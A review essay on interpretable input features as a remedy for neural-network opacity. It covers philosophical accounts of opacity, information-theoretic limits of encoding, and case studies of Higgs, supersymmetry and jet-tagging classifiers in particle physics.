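# Interpretable input features as a remedy for opacity in neural networks

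## Why high-dimensional inputs make neural networks hard to understand

Interpretable input features are quantities that people can name and reason about, such as a patient's age or the curve of a bird's beak. Engineers give them to a neural network in place of the thousands of pixels, sensor readings or codes in the original record. They are one proposed remedy for opacity, which means that human experts cannot say, on inspection, why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. Researchers have tried the remedy in particle physics, medicine, image recognition, language modelling, driving and public services, sometimes for a whole model and sometimes for one module of a larger system. Its drawback is that any summary of the data may leave out something the answer depends on. It also assumes a particular cause of opacity, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the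 cause.

A neural network is a mathematical function composed of many small units. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes each unit, or neuron, as multiplying its inputs by weights, adding the results and a constant, and passing the sum through an activation function that acts as a threshold. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A training algorithm sets the weights. It starts from initial values and adjusts them step by step so that the network's predictions on labelled examples, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names, come closer to the true labels. Engineers then test the network on examples not used in training.

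The raw input is the data as recorded, and its dimension is how many numbers it contains. A feature is a quantity computed from the raw input and given to a model, and the encoder is whatever computes it. In older machine learning, as Melchior (2022) recounts in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Learning Interpretable Features*, subject experts designed the features and fed them into fairly simple models, a practice known as feature engineering. Deep networks, which have many layers, made that work seem unnecessary. They take in the raw input and form a learned representation, a set of internal numbers whose meaning is shaped by training rather than defined by a person.

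### What dimension does to an explanation

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The effect of one value may depend on another, so understanding the classifier also means considering combinations of values. An input with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 11.3 billion for the image, compared with 45 for an input of ten features, few enough to plot and inspect one by one. If every neuron in the first layer receives the whole image, each also needs 150,528 weights.

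The same arithmetic limits the software that people use to explain predictions. Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output, and the best founded of them borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. With n inputs, the share of input i is

s(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their values and the rest take values from other examples. In words, s(i) is what input i adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could join. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets. The 50,176 positions in a 224 by 224 grid form a number of sets that has more than 15,000 digits. Sampling brings the work down, but de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable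 Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, still judged the method ill-suited to inputs of this kind.

Other methods need less computation, and many of them measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They produce a heat map with as many numbers as the image, and de Mijolla and colleagues printed several such maps of the same prediction that looked quite different. They had trained a network to predict whether photographs of celebrities carried the label "attractive". A heat map of pixels cannot show whether the person's gender affects the prediction, which is an obvious question to ask about such a network. When they used a second network to vary named attributes of the faces and computed Shapley values for those attributes, gender had the largest influence. Women in the data were more than twice as likely as men to carry the label.

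In another experiment, De Mijolla and colleagues turned images into Fourier modes, which describe a picture by how fast its brightness varies across the frame. They grouped the 224 by 224 modes into 25 frequency bands, which made the Shapley calculation easy. They used this encoding only to explain the classifier, which still took pixels as input. Their results therefore support the view that a readable explanation needs few features, but do not show whether a network that receives only those features would predict as well.

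### Two accounts of where opacity comes from

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, comes close to the position that the trouble is simply too many numbers, in which case any reduction should help. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it predicts a given output from a given input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. The choice of input features is relevant to inference-opacity. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque if the order of its training examples affected the result and nobody recorded it.

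Søgaard proposes finding the source of each kind of opacity by adding a single property of neural networks to a model that people can follow and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. The model could be a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules) or a small naive Bayes classifier (which combines one simple probability for each input). Removing properties from a network would be a worse test, because the network may have several sources of opacity and could stay opaque after one is removed.

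Size alone can make a model hard to understand. Søgaard imagines a naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For a short review, one can say that these four positive words outweighed those two negative ones. The arithmetic is just as simple for longer reviews, but soon more words matter than a person can hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with a million nested conditions is hard to follow for the same reason. Nonlinearity, meaning that the output does not change in proportion to the input, is not enough to make a model opaque, since small decision trees are nonlinear and clear. Søgaard answers the objection that a chain of nonlinear steps on a high-dimensional input is unclear by classing high dimensionality as a form of size, which he already lists as a source of opacity.

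The property that matters most for choosing features is what he calls instrumentality, which means that networks rely on internal variables nobody has defined. He adds such a variable to a decision tree by letting one node test an object's mass, computed as volume times density, and finds the tree as clear as before. The example favors his argument because everybody already has a word for mass. He argues more convincingly that any combination of two or three inputs can be written out and read, and that when a combination is unreadable, it is usually because it has too many inputs. He admits he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, and offers as a bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque.

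*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) lists more sources, eight in all. Several lie outside the model. Users may lack skills, tools or computing resources, or they may depend on colleagues whose work they cannot judge. The people who understood an old program may have retired, or a company may keep its system secret. Two of the eight lie in the system's own structure. One is complexity, which comes from the number of elements and how they interact. Unlike Søgaard, Mann and colleagues list nonlinearity among its causes. The other is what they call foreign representation. A network may hold a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form, as when a pattern spread over many neurons matches the human concept "tree". Or the content itself may be foreign, because the network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people.

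There is good evidence that foreign content exists. De Mijolla and colleagues altered a photograph of a horse almost imperceptibly, and an ordinary classifier changed its answer to "ship". Their 2020 analysis traced the error to high-frequency detail. A second classifier, trained to resist such alterations, relied on the picture's large-scale structure and kept its answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls the general difficulty "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains his view that a representation can be implicit, so that finding out what it refers to requires some inference or transformation, and that the methods for doing this are often unknown for deep networks.

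The two diagnoses lead to different advice, with the size account favoring few features and the foreign-representation account favoring familiar ones. Mann and colleagues suggest reducing complexity through feature extraction and other simplifications, which agrees with Søgaard's call for models with fewer parameters. To address foreign representation, they suggest mapping the network's internal patterns to human concepts, coining new concepts where no existing one fits, or designing the system from the start to exclude foreign representations.

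A model can meet one of the two demands, few inputs and meaningful ones, without meeting the other. Suppose a bank's network compresses each loan application into a single number z, and the bank refuses the loan whenever z exceeds 0.6. The rule has only one input, but a loan officer who reads it learns nothing about the applicant. Melchior points out that the outputs of compression methods in actual use are not interpretable in themselves and typically still number in the hundreds. Other models have inputs that are each easy to understand but too numerous. Even a pixel has a plain meaning, since it is the brightness of one colour at one point. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, counts linear models as interpretable but adds that they largely stop being so when they have hundreds of features and complex interaction terms.

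*Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* distinguishes access opacity from semantic opacity. Access opacity concerns whether people can find the relevant parts of a system and their roles, and it grows with the system's size and structure. Semantic opacity arises when people cannot attach a meaning to what the system stores or to the inferences it makes. Facchini and Termine hold that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other, though one may contribute to the other in practice.

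Søgaard could answer that z is obscure only because a large network computes it, and that the encoder's parameters should be counted too. That seems right but incomplete. Suppose a large network's single output reliably tracks something familiar, such as whether a bird's beak is curved. On the size account, this encoder is as opaque as the one that computes z. Yet for someone who wants to know why a program classified the bird as a hawk, the difference between "z was 0.7" and "the beak is curved" is most of what matters. Familiar names therefore help people understand a decision in a way that a small number of features alone cannot, provided the names accurately describe the quantities they label. Experiments with users are needed to determine how many features people can follow at once; Melchior cites the psychologist George Miller's old estimate of about seven items in working memory.

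### Kinds of encoder

The oldest kind of encoder is a formula or rule that an expert writes down. A doctor divides weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres to get the body mass index, and a physicist multiplies mass by velocity to get momentum. Anyone can inspect such an encoder in full, calculate its value by hand, and predict how that value will change when a measurement changes. But a formula that is easy to read can still be hard to interpret. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) reports that linear models often match deep networks only when they use heavily engineered features, and that heavier engineering makes each weight in the model harder to interpret. The deep network at least starts from quantities with an obvious meaning. If an expert gives a model the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages, people can still inspect the formula, but they will find it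 harder to say what the model's weight on that feature means.

Nobody can write a formula in pixel values for a curved beak, or for many other things that people recognise at a glance. Instead, engineers collect images, ask people to mark whether the beak in each is curved, and train a detector to predict the mark. A feature of this sort is called a concept, and a network that first predicts concepts and then predicts its answer from them alone is called a concept bottleneck model. The last step can be very simple, perhaps a weighted sum of a few dozen scores. But the detector, or encoder, is itself a neural network that takes the full image as input, so explaining why it gave "curved beak" a score of 0.9 is the original problem again. People can at least look at the photograph and check whether the beak is curved, without knowing how the detector reached its score. This check is limited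 because the exact score may carry information that the concept's name does not express, a problem known as leakage.

Detectors trained without labels require even more caution, because people name them only after training. De Mijolla and colleagues tried one on images of handwritten digits. It separated the digit's value from the writing style fairly well, but stroke thickness and hole size changed together, so an explanation in terms of "stroke thickness" would have been partly about hole size. A feature that looked like writing style also mixed sevens with nines.

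A language model can also serve as the encoder. People write a fixed list of questions, such as whether a doctor's note mentions a recent fall. The model answers each question for every record, and the answers become the features. This avoids collecting labels for each concept, and people can reword questions they dislike. Each feature is defined by a sentence in ordinary language, so the definition is easy to read. But the definition doesn't explain how the model arrives at its answer, and the model has the most parameters of these encoders, which on Søgaard's account makes it the most opaque.

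Other researchers leave the high-dimensional network as it is and translate it after training. They look for a small set of readable quantities, usually formulas from the relevant field, that a simple model can use to reproduce the network's outputs. The simple model may then replace the network or only describe it. Søgaard compares the task to summarising a long book. A shorter summary is easier to grasp but less faithful to the original, and the researcher has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Current pruning methods remove far too few parameters to make a network readable on their own. Removing 95% of the parameters from a network with a million still leaves 50,000.

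All of these encoders can also sit between the modules of a larger system, where one module's output is the next one's input. Any of them can make a network harder to understand. Facchini and Termine observe that preparing data for a network often puts the data in a form that the people concerned cannot understand, and that often no one can recover the original record from the features.

### What encoding loses and why it can still help

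Let X be the raw input, Y the answer to be predicted, and φ(X) the features that an encoder φ computes from X. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y; it equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y before and after one learns X. Then

I(φ(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Features computed from the data can never contain more information about the answer than the data itself. This is the data processing inequality, and it applies to both a physicist's formula and a trained detector. The amounts of information are equal when the features are complete, meaning that they contain everything in the raw input that bears on the answer. An encoder can therefore drop part of the input without losing information about the answer. In Melchior's example of classifying galaxies from images, a galaxy's type does not depend on its orientation, so an encoder may discard the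 orientation.

Tossing two fair coins illustrates the inequality. Let X be the two results and Y be whether they match. X determines Y, so it carries one bit of information about Y. An encoder that reports only the first coin keeps none of that bit, because the first result alone doesn't help predict a match. An encoder that reports "same" or "different" keeps all of it. Both encoders reduce the input from two dimensions to one, but keeping the information depends on whether the person who chose the feature knew that the combination mattered.

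Learned representations obey the inequality too. Each layer is computed from the one before, so information about the answer cannot increase from layer to layer. But training penalises wrong predictions, so it tends to preserve the information the task needs. A person who chooses the features in advance has only their own knowledge of the subject to guide them. The basic drawback of interpretable features is therefore that they can leave out information the task needs, and this loss is likely to be greatest where experts know least.

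Yet engineers who replace raw data with features often find that accuracy rises. There are two explanations, one of which concerns the capacity of the model. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory of information, the encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. Real readers have limited computation, so the paper defines usable information as how much seeing the input improves the best predictions that a permitted family of models can make. By this measure, decryption creates usable information. Similarly, in the two-coin example, a model that can only add up weighted inputs gets no usable information from the separate coins, but gets the full bit from "same" or "different".

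Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality concerns Shannon information, not usable information.

The other explanation is a shortage of data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, never gains from processing its input. They then study a classifier that estimates the centre of each of two classes from examples and assigns a new case to the nearer centre. Its estimation errors add up across dimensions. When the centres lie four standard deviations apart and each class has 100 training examples, their formula gives an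 error rate of about 29% in 10,000 dimensions. If an encoder first reduces the input to 100 dimensions without bringing the centres closer together, the rate falls to about 3%, compared with 2.3% for the ideal classifier. With 10,000 examples of each class, the classifier reaches about 3% without the encoder. For balanced training data, the formula shows some gain from the encoder at any finite number of examples, but the gain is very small when data is plentiful.

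Turgeman and Tirer also report trends consistent with the theory in experiments on practical deep classifiers, where they removed noise from images or encoded them before classification. However, their theorem requires the encoder to preserve the whole difference between the classes. They show how to find such an encoder from unlabelled data, but it is a matrix of numbers whose outputs may not correspond to anything people can name. Features that people choose for their meaning may not meet the theorem's condition, and if they don't, the loss of information about the classes can outweigh the gain from encoding.

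Much raw data has already been through an encoder, which also blurs the distinction between features and raw data. In *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, Warden, an engineer who spent over a decade on graphics and image processing, gives the example of camera images. A camera's sensor records values roughly proportional to the number of photons that strike it, in a mosaic of colours called a Bayer pattern. Software resamples the mosaic into a regular grid, adjusts the white balance, and applies gamma correction, which assigns more of the available codes to dark tones because the human eye distinguishes those more finely. Warden regards these steps as feature engineering for human vision and suspects, though he has not tested it, that they help neural networks as they help people.

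In Warden's own work with motion sensors, processing the readings before giving them to a model sometimes reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. One team fed a gesture recogniser with orientation estimates computed inside the sensor. When shortages forced the team to use a different sensor with worse estimates, they recovered much of the lost accuracy by using the unprocessed readings instead. In another project, Warden could not tell from six curves of acceleration and rotation whether a volunteer had made the right gesture with a magic wand. He reconstructed the wand's path through space to view it, then tried the drawn path as input to the model, and accuracy improved. Users who saw the same drawing could work out why the model had missed a gesture and change how they moved.

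## Detecting Higgs bosons from physicists' formulas or from raw measurements

Particle physicists have long used formulas to compute features for their classifiers, so their field is a good place to measure what is lost by this practice. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) trained networks on the same simulated collisions using three different inputs: measurements of the particles' momenta, features computed from those measurements by formula, and both together.

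### The simulated collisions

The Large Hadron Collider produces about 100 billion collisions an hour, of which roughly 300 yield a Higgs boson. The boson decays almost immediately, and detectors record only the lighter particles it decays into. Physicists must separate these collisions, the signal, from a far larger background of collisions that produce similar particles.

In the HIGGS benchmark, the signal is a hypothetical chain of decays. A heavy neutral Higgs boson decays into a W boson and a charged Higgs boson. The charged Higgs boson decays into a second W boson and the light Higgs boson that physicists observed in 2012, which then decays into two bottom quarks. In the background process, two top quarks each decay into a W boson and a bottom quark. Both processes end with two W bosons and two bottom quarks, so they can't be distinguished by counting particles.

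Quarks reach the detector as jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Baldi and colleagues kept events in which one W boson produced two more jets and the other produced an electron or muon plus a neutrino, which escapes undetected. They described each event with 21 numbers, called low-level features. Each of the four jets has a momentum across the beam, two angles and a tag that marks likely bottom quarks. The electron or muon has three momentum values, and the last two numbers give the size and direction of the missing momentum across the beam. Momentum in that plane should add up to zero, so any imbalance is evidence of the neutrino. The simulation supplied 11 million labelled events, with 500,000 used as the test set.

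### From momenta to masses

The high-level features are seven invariant masses. If a particle decays into two others with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, its mass m follows from

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

in units where the speed of light is 1. A jet's own mass is usually small compared with its energy, so the size of its momentum is nearly equal to its energy. If θ is the angle between the two jets, |p₁ + p₂|² is then E₁² + E₂² + 2E₁E₂ cos θ, and the formula reduces to

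m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ).

Two jets might have energies of 60 and 80 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) and be about 129 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is about −0.63, so m² is about 2 × 60 × 80 × 1.63, and m is about 125 GeV, the mass of the light Higgs boson. A Higgs boson that decayed at rest would produce two jets of 62.5 GeV in opposite directions, and the formula would again give 125 GeV. If the jets of 60 and 80 GeV were only 60 degrees apart, the result would be about 69 GeV.

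The mass therefore stays the same however fast the parent particle was moving, while the energies and angles change. In signal events, the combined mass of the two bottom-quark jets clusters around 125 GeV, though the detector blurs the peak somewhat. In background events, the two jets come from different top quarks, so their combined mass need not be near that value. A physicist can predict where the peak should be before looking at the data and can name the particle that causes it.

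A single momentum component can't be interpreted this way, because a 60 GeV jet could come from any of these particles. The angle around the beam is even less informative on its own. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023), which uses the same dataset, leaves these angles out because the detector's symmetry makes their distribution uniform. But the difference between two such angles helps determine a mass.

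Two of the seven masses should peak at the W boson's mass in both signal and background events. Two more should peak at the top quark's mass in background events, and the other three at the masses of the three Higgs bosons in signal events. The detector cannot measure the neutrino's momentum along the beam, so Baldi and colleagues used the known mass of the W boson, 80.4 GeV, to estimate it. They chose the momentum that brings the combined mass of the neutrino and its partner closest to that value.

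### Shallow and deep networks

The shallow network, a standard tool in the field at the time, had one hidden layer of 300 neurons. The deep network had five layers, with 300 neurons in each hidden layer. The main score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random signal event above a random background event. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Baldi and colleagues also calculated the expected significance of a discovery from 100 signal events among about 1,000 background events. Significance measures how many standard deviations an excess of events is above chance, and physicists conventionally require five before announcing a new particle.

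| Network and score | 21 measurements | 7 masses | All 28 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, AUC | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep, AUC | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Shallow, significance | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Deep, significance | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Replacing the measurements with masses raised the shallow network's AUC by 0.044 but lowered the deep network's by 0.080. With the deep network, a hundred signal events were almost enough for a discovery when it used the measurements, but far from enough when it used the masses.

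The masses helped the shallow network because a mass depends on products of energies and on cosines of angles, and a network with one hidden layer needs many neurons to approximate such a function. As Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson (2018) point out in *Deep Learning and Its Application to LHC Physics*, the masses are strict functions of the measurements, so they add no information. Calculating them in advance makes the information already in the measurements usable, in the sense that Xu and colleagues define.

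A further experiment by Baldi and colleagues supports this explanation. With 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 300, a shallow network scored 0.788 on the measurements and 0.783 on the masses, so the masses no longer had an advantage. Even with 10,000 neurons, it reached only 0.790 on the measurements, compared with 0.841 on the full set, which suggests that it still could not compute everything the formulas supplied. Depth improved the score more than width did for a similar number of parameters. The five-layer network scored 0.885 on the full set with 279,901 parameters, while the 10,000-neuron network had 300,001.

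The deep network lost accuracy on the masses because the seven masses leave out information that helps distinguish the two processes, such as the bottom-quark tags and much of the detail about the decay products' directions. Results for networks of different depths suggest that the features were the limit. On the measurements, the AUC rose from 0.836 with three layers to 0.888 with six, but on the masses it stayed between 0.791 and 0.800. The true loss may be larger than the measured one. A stronger network can show only that a weaker one fell short, and Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2022) note in *Deep Learning From Four Vectors* that nobody can calculate the best possible score without building the ideal classifier.

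Adding the masses to the measurements raised the deep network's score by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network discovers by itself what the masses express. The scores show that it extracts nearly all of the useful information in the masses, but not that any of its neurons represents a mass. The team also used the masses to describe which events each network selected, even when the network had not received them as input. They set each classifier to reject 90% of the background and examined the events it kept. The shallow network trained on masses mostly kept events with masses near the expected peaks. The deep network trained on measurements kept those and also recovered signal events with masses more typical of the background.

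### Why supersymmetry gave a different result

The second benchmark, SUSY, simulates a search for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones. The signal is a pair of charged supersymmetric particles, each of which decays into a W boson and an invisible neutral particle. Each W boson then decays into an electron or muon and a neutrino. The background is an ordinary pair of W bosons that decay in the same way. Four particles go undetected in the signal and two in the background, too many to reconstruct the masses as in the Higgs case. Physicists had instead devised formulas that use partial information. One, the stransverse mass, estimates the mass of particles produced in pairs when part of each decay is invisible.

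The choice of input made much less difference here than on HIGGS. The shallow network scored 0.867 on the measurements, 0.863 on the formulas and 0.875 on both. The best deep network scored 0.876, 0.869 and 0.879, so restricting it to formulas lowered its score by 0.007, less than a tenth of the loss on HIGGS. On the measurements alone, the shallow network came within 0.009 of the deep one, so there was little complicated structure for the formulas to miss. Guest and colleagues conclude that the task needs only simple linear functions of the measurements, but the scores don't establish this, because even a network with one hidden layer is nonlinear.

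SUSY has eight measurements and ten formulas, so encoding the measurements as formulas increased the number of inputs. The small loss in performance therefore isn't evidence that a smaller set of inputs would do nearly as well. The difference was also modest in *Improving smuon searches with Neural Networks* (2024), which covers the search for another supersymmetric particle, the smuon. Networks with formulas had somewhat higher AUCs than networks with measurements alone.

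### Richer formulas and rawer data

Later results on the HIGGS data have not changed the ranking. *Initialization of a Polyharmonic Cascade, Launch and Testing* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.884 to 0.885 for a new 20-layer design trained on all 28 features, matching the five-layer network of 2014. Researchers have mostly studied whether a better set of formulas could close the gap on other Higgs tasks, with varying results.

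Telling apart two heavy Higgs bosons of nearly equal mass was an unfavourable case for the formulas. *Signal mixture estimation for degenerate heavy Higgses using a deep neural network* (2018) describes adding them in stages. A single angle gave an AUC of 0.605, two more quantities raised it to 0.618, and all the remaining formulas together raised it only to 0.623. The raw momenta still contained information that none of the formulas captured.

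In *Lorentz Boost Networks*, Erdmann, Geiser and colleagues (2018) tested a larger set of 26 formulas for distinguishing top-quark pairs accompanied by a Higgs boson from top-quark pairs accompanied by two other bottom quarks. They compared the formulas with 32 numbers giving the energy and momentum of eight particles. The 32 numbers gave better results when the researchers used the simulation's records to put each jet in a fixed position according to its origin. Real data contain no such records, but the jets can still be sorted by momentum, and with that ordering the formulas gave better results. Most of the formulas give the same value whatever the order of the jets, while a plain network has to learn which jet is which.

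A hybrid network did best in both arrangements. Its first stage learns weights for adding particles together and recalculates each combination as it would appear if another combination were at rest. It then applies standard formulas for masses, momenta and angles. Many of the learned combinations resembled top quarks, so physicists could partly interpret them. However, the best version for jets in fixed positions passed a large number of features, 143, to the next stage.

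Formulas can also include constants that are not in the data. *Enhanced Higgs to τ⁺τ⁻ Searches with Deep Learning* (2014) examined Higgs bosons that decay into pairs of tau particles. Deep networks trained only on raw measurements performed nearly as well as those given every feature, and the paper attributes part of the remaining gap to a formula that includes the known mass of the tau. A constant is the same for every event, so it adds no information about any one of them, but the network doesn't have to infer its value from examples. Formulas remain useful to newer designs. *Attention to the strengths of physical interactions* (2022) reports gains from adding features of particle pairs to transformer and graph networks, with invariant masses contributing the most.

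The 21 "raw" measurements are themselves the output of an encoder. The collider's detectors have about 100 million sensors, and Guest and colleagues describe how software turns their signals first into tracks and clusters of energy, then into particles with estimated momenta. Recent work skips much of this reconstruction. The network in *Hits to Higgs* (2025) takes in the individual points where particles struck the detector. With about 38,000 training events, it only matched a network that received reconstructed jets with a weak bottom-quark tag. Its successor in *AlphaHits* (2026) reaches an AUC of 0.932 with tracking data alone, against 0.877 for a network given jets reconstructed from tracks. When both also receive energy measurements, the scores are 0.944 and 0.924. Some of the difference may come from the tag, which reduces the information about a jet's origin to yes or no. These figures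 come from different simulated events than the HIGGS scores and can't be compared with them, but as in 2014, the network given less processed data did better.

### What the scores leave out

Replacing 21 measurements with seven masses makes the input easier to inspect, because there are only 21 pairs of variables to plot instead of 210. But the network stays almost the same size. The five-layer network has 279,901 parameters with all 28 inputs and would have 273,601 with only the seven masses. Søgaard traces opacity to size, so on his account the two networks are almost equally opaque.

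A fully readable model also needs a simple final stage, which reduces accuracy on HIGGS. *NODE-GAM* (2021) tests additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results, so a person can plot everything the model does. Such a model misclassified 29.7% of HIGGS events. Allowing pairs of features to interact reduced the error to 25.7%, and an unrestricted network reduced it to 21.0%. Classifying these events apparently depends on combinations of three or more features.

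SUSY is easier than HIGGS to classify with a simple model. *Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition* (2024) fits a model limited to single features and pairs of features. With 10,000 training events from SUSY, it reached an AUC of 0.855, and a version with only seven pairs and 64 coefficients reached 0.841. The same method scored 0.738 on HIGGS with 50,000 training events, even though its input included the seven masses.

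Accuracy and readability can also conflict within a single formula. In *Consistent Feature Construction with Constrained Genetic Programming for Experimental Physics*, Cherrier, Poli and colleagues (2019) used a program to evolve formulas for the tau-pair task under rules that forbid, for instance, adding an energy to an angle. Adding the usual invariant mass to the measurements raised a tree-based classifier's accuracy by 2.91 percentage points. The best evolved formula raised it by 3.82, but it was a long ratio of momenta and cosines with no intuitive meaning to physicists. A set of five simpler formulas raised it by 3.71, so most of the gain was available in a readable form, though it required more features.

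All of these AUCs come from simulations, which may misrepresent how the measurements vary together. Guest and colleagues consider this a greater danger for networks that use many low-level inputs, because such networks may exploit a flaw in the simulation that nobody notices. Physicists can compare a network's outputs on real and simulated events from a neighbouring region of the data, but a match does not show how the network works. Guest and colleagues also observe that physicists can describe a traditional analysis, but not a trained network, in tables and prose that others can reinterpret under a new theory. These are plausible reasons to use masses as inputs even if the AUC is lower.

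It is unknown whether physicists understand the mass-based network better. Baldi and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict either network's output, explain its errors or spot a fault in the simulation. Cherrier and colleagues report that experts in high-energy physics confirmed that their formulas were interpretable, but they describe no formal test.

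## Rebuilding a particle-jet classifier from readable quantities

For the HIGGS benchmark, physicists wrote their formulas first, and a deep network that received only those formulas lost accuracy. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, training a network on raw measurements and then searching for a few readable quantities from which a smaller classifier can reproduce the network's decisions. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) tried this on classifying particle jets, a task on which a network had slightly outperformed the physicists' formulas.

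### Jets and their origins

Quarks and gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) cannot exist alone, so when a collision ejects one, it turns into a jet. A light quark or a gluon usually produces a jet with one dense core, or prong. A fast-moving W boson decays into two quarks that travel so close together that the detector records a single jet with two prongs. A fast top quark produces a jet with three prongs. Physicists use software called a tagger to infer what started a jet.

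Faucett and colleagues used five million simulated collisions, half with jets from W bosons and half with jets from light quarks and gluons. They represented each jet as an image of 32 by 32 cells, with each cell holding the momentum perpendicular to the beam that particles deposited there. A convolutional network given these 1,024 numbers for each jet reached an AUC of 0.9531.

Physicists already had six quantities, or observables, for this task. The strongest is the jet's mass, which clusters around the W boson's mass in W jets and gives an AUC of 0.898 by itself. Four others compare the spread of energy among triples of cells with its spread among pairs. The sixth measures how much better two prongs describe the jet than one. A small network given all six scored 0.9504, which is 0.0027 below the image network. That gap is tiny but about nine times its statistical uncertainty, so the image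 network was apparently using information that the six observables lacked.

### Comparing two classifiers pair by pair

An AUC cannot identify the missing information, because two classifiers can have the same AUC while making their mistakes on different jets. Faucett and colleagues therefore defined average decision ordering, which compares two classifiers with each other instead of with the true labels. Take any pair made of one signal jet x and one background jet y. Classifiers f and g rank the pair alike if

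(f(x) − f(y)) · (g(x) − g(y)) > 0,

and their average decision ordering is the share of all such pairs that they rank alike. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0.5 if their rankings are unrelated.

Suppose there are only four jets:

| Jet | Origin | Network's score | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W boson | 0.9 | 8 |
| B | W boson | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | quark or gluon | 0.2 | 5 |
| D | quark or gluon | 0.6 | 7 |

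Two signal jets, A and B, and two background jets, C and D, make four signal-background pairs. The network and the observable both correctly rank A above C and D, and both wrongly rank D above B. They differ only on B and C, which the network ranks correctly. They rank three of the four pairs alike, so the average decision ordering is 0.75. The network's AUC is also 0.75, because it ranks three pairs correctly, while the observable ranks two correctly and has an AUC of 0.5.

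The search uses this measure in rounds. Faucett and colleagues first find the pairs that the image network and the current readable classifier rank differently. In the example, the only such pair is B and C. They then calculate how well each candidate observable agrees with the image network on only those pairs. They add the best candidate to the list, train a new small network on all the observables chosen so far, and look again for pairs that the new network and the image network rank differently. The image network never changes. In the example, a candidate that ranks B above C would be added in the next round.

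The image network's rankings guide the search better than the true labels do, because the network's mistakes are mostly ones that any good classifier would make. Some W jets look so much like background that no classifier could rank them correctly, and a search guided by the labels keeps returning to pairs that include them. When Faucett and colleagues tried searching with the labels, the AUC never rose above 0.951.

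### Energy flow polynomials and the seventh observable

The candidates came from a family of formulas called energy flow polynomials. One of the simplest is

E = Σ z_a z_b θ_ab,

where z_a is the share of the jet's momentum in cell a, θ_ab is the angular distance between cells a and b, and the sum runs over all choices of a and b. If two cells 0.4 apart each hold half the momentum, the sum counts the pair twice, and E is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one cell holds all the momentum, E is 0. With the distance squared, the formula is roughly proportional to the square of the jet's mass divided by its momentum, so the family includes something very close to a quantity that physicists already use.

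Other members of the family multiply the shares and distances of three, four or more cells. By varying the number of cells, the distances included, and the powers of shares and distances, Faucett and colleagues obtained 7,545 candidates. Starting from the six known observables, the search selected

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad).

If a jet's energy sits at only two points, at least two of the cells a, b and c must coincide. The distance between them is then zero, which makes the whole product zero. The observable therefore measures how far a jet departs from a two-prong pattern. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the most energetic cells.

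| Input to the classifier | AUC | Average decision ordering with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass alone | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| Six known observables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six known observables and the seventh | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 polynomials | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Image of 1,024 cells | 0.9531 | 1 |

Adding the seventh observable closes the AUC gap with the image network to within statistical uncertainty. Agreement between the two classifiers hardly changes, staying at 0.971, so they still rank about 3% of pairs differently. Full agreement is too strict a standard, because two trainings of the same image network would also disagree on some pairs. Even so, the result is better described as an equally good readable classifier than as a translation of the network. Faucett and colleagues accept that the network uses information their seven observables do not capture.

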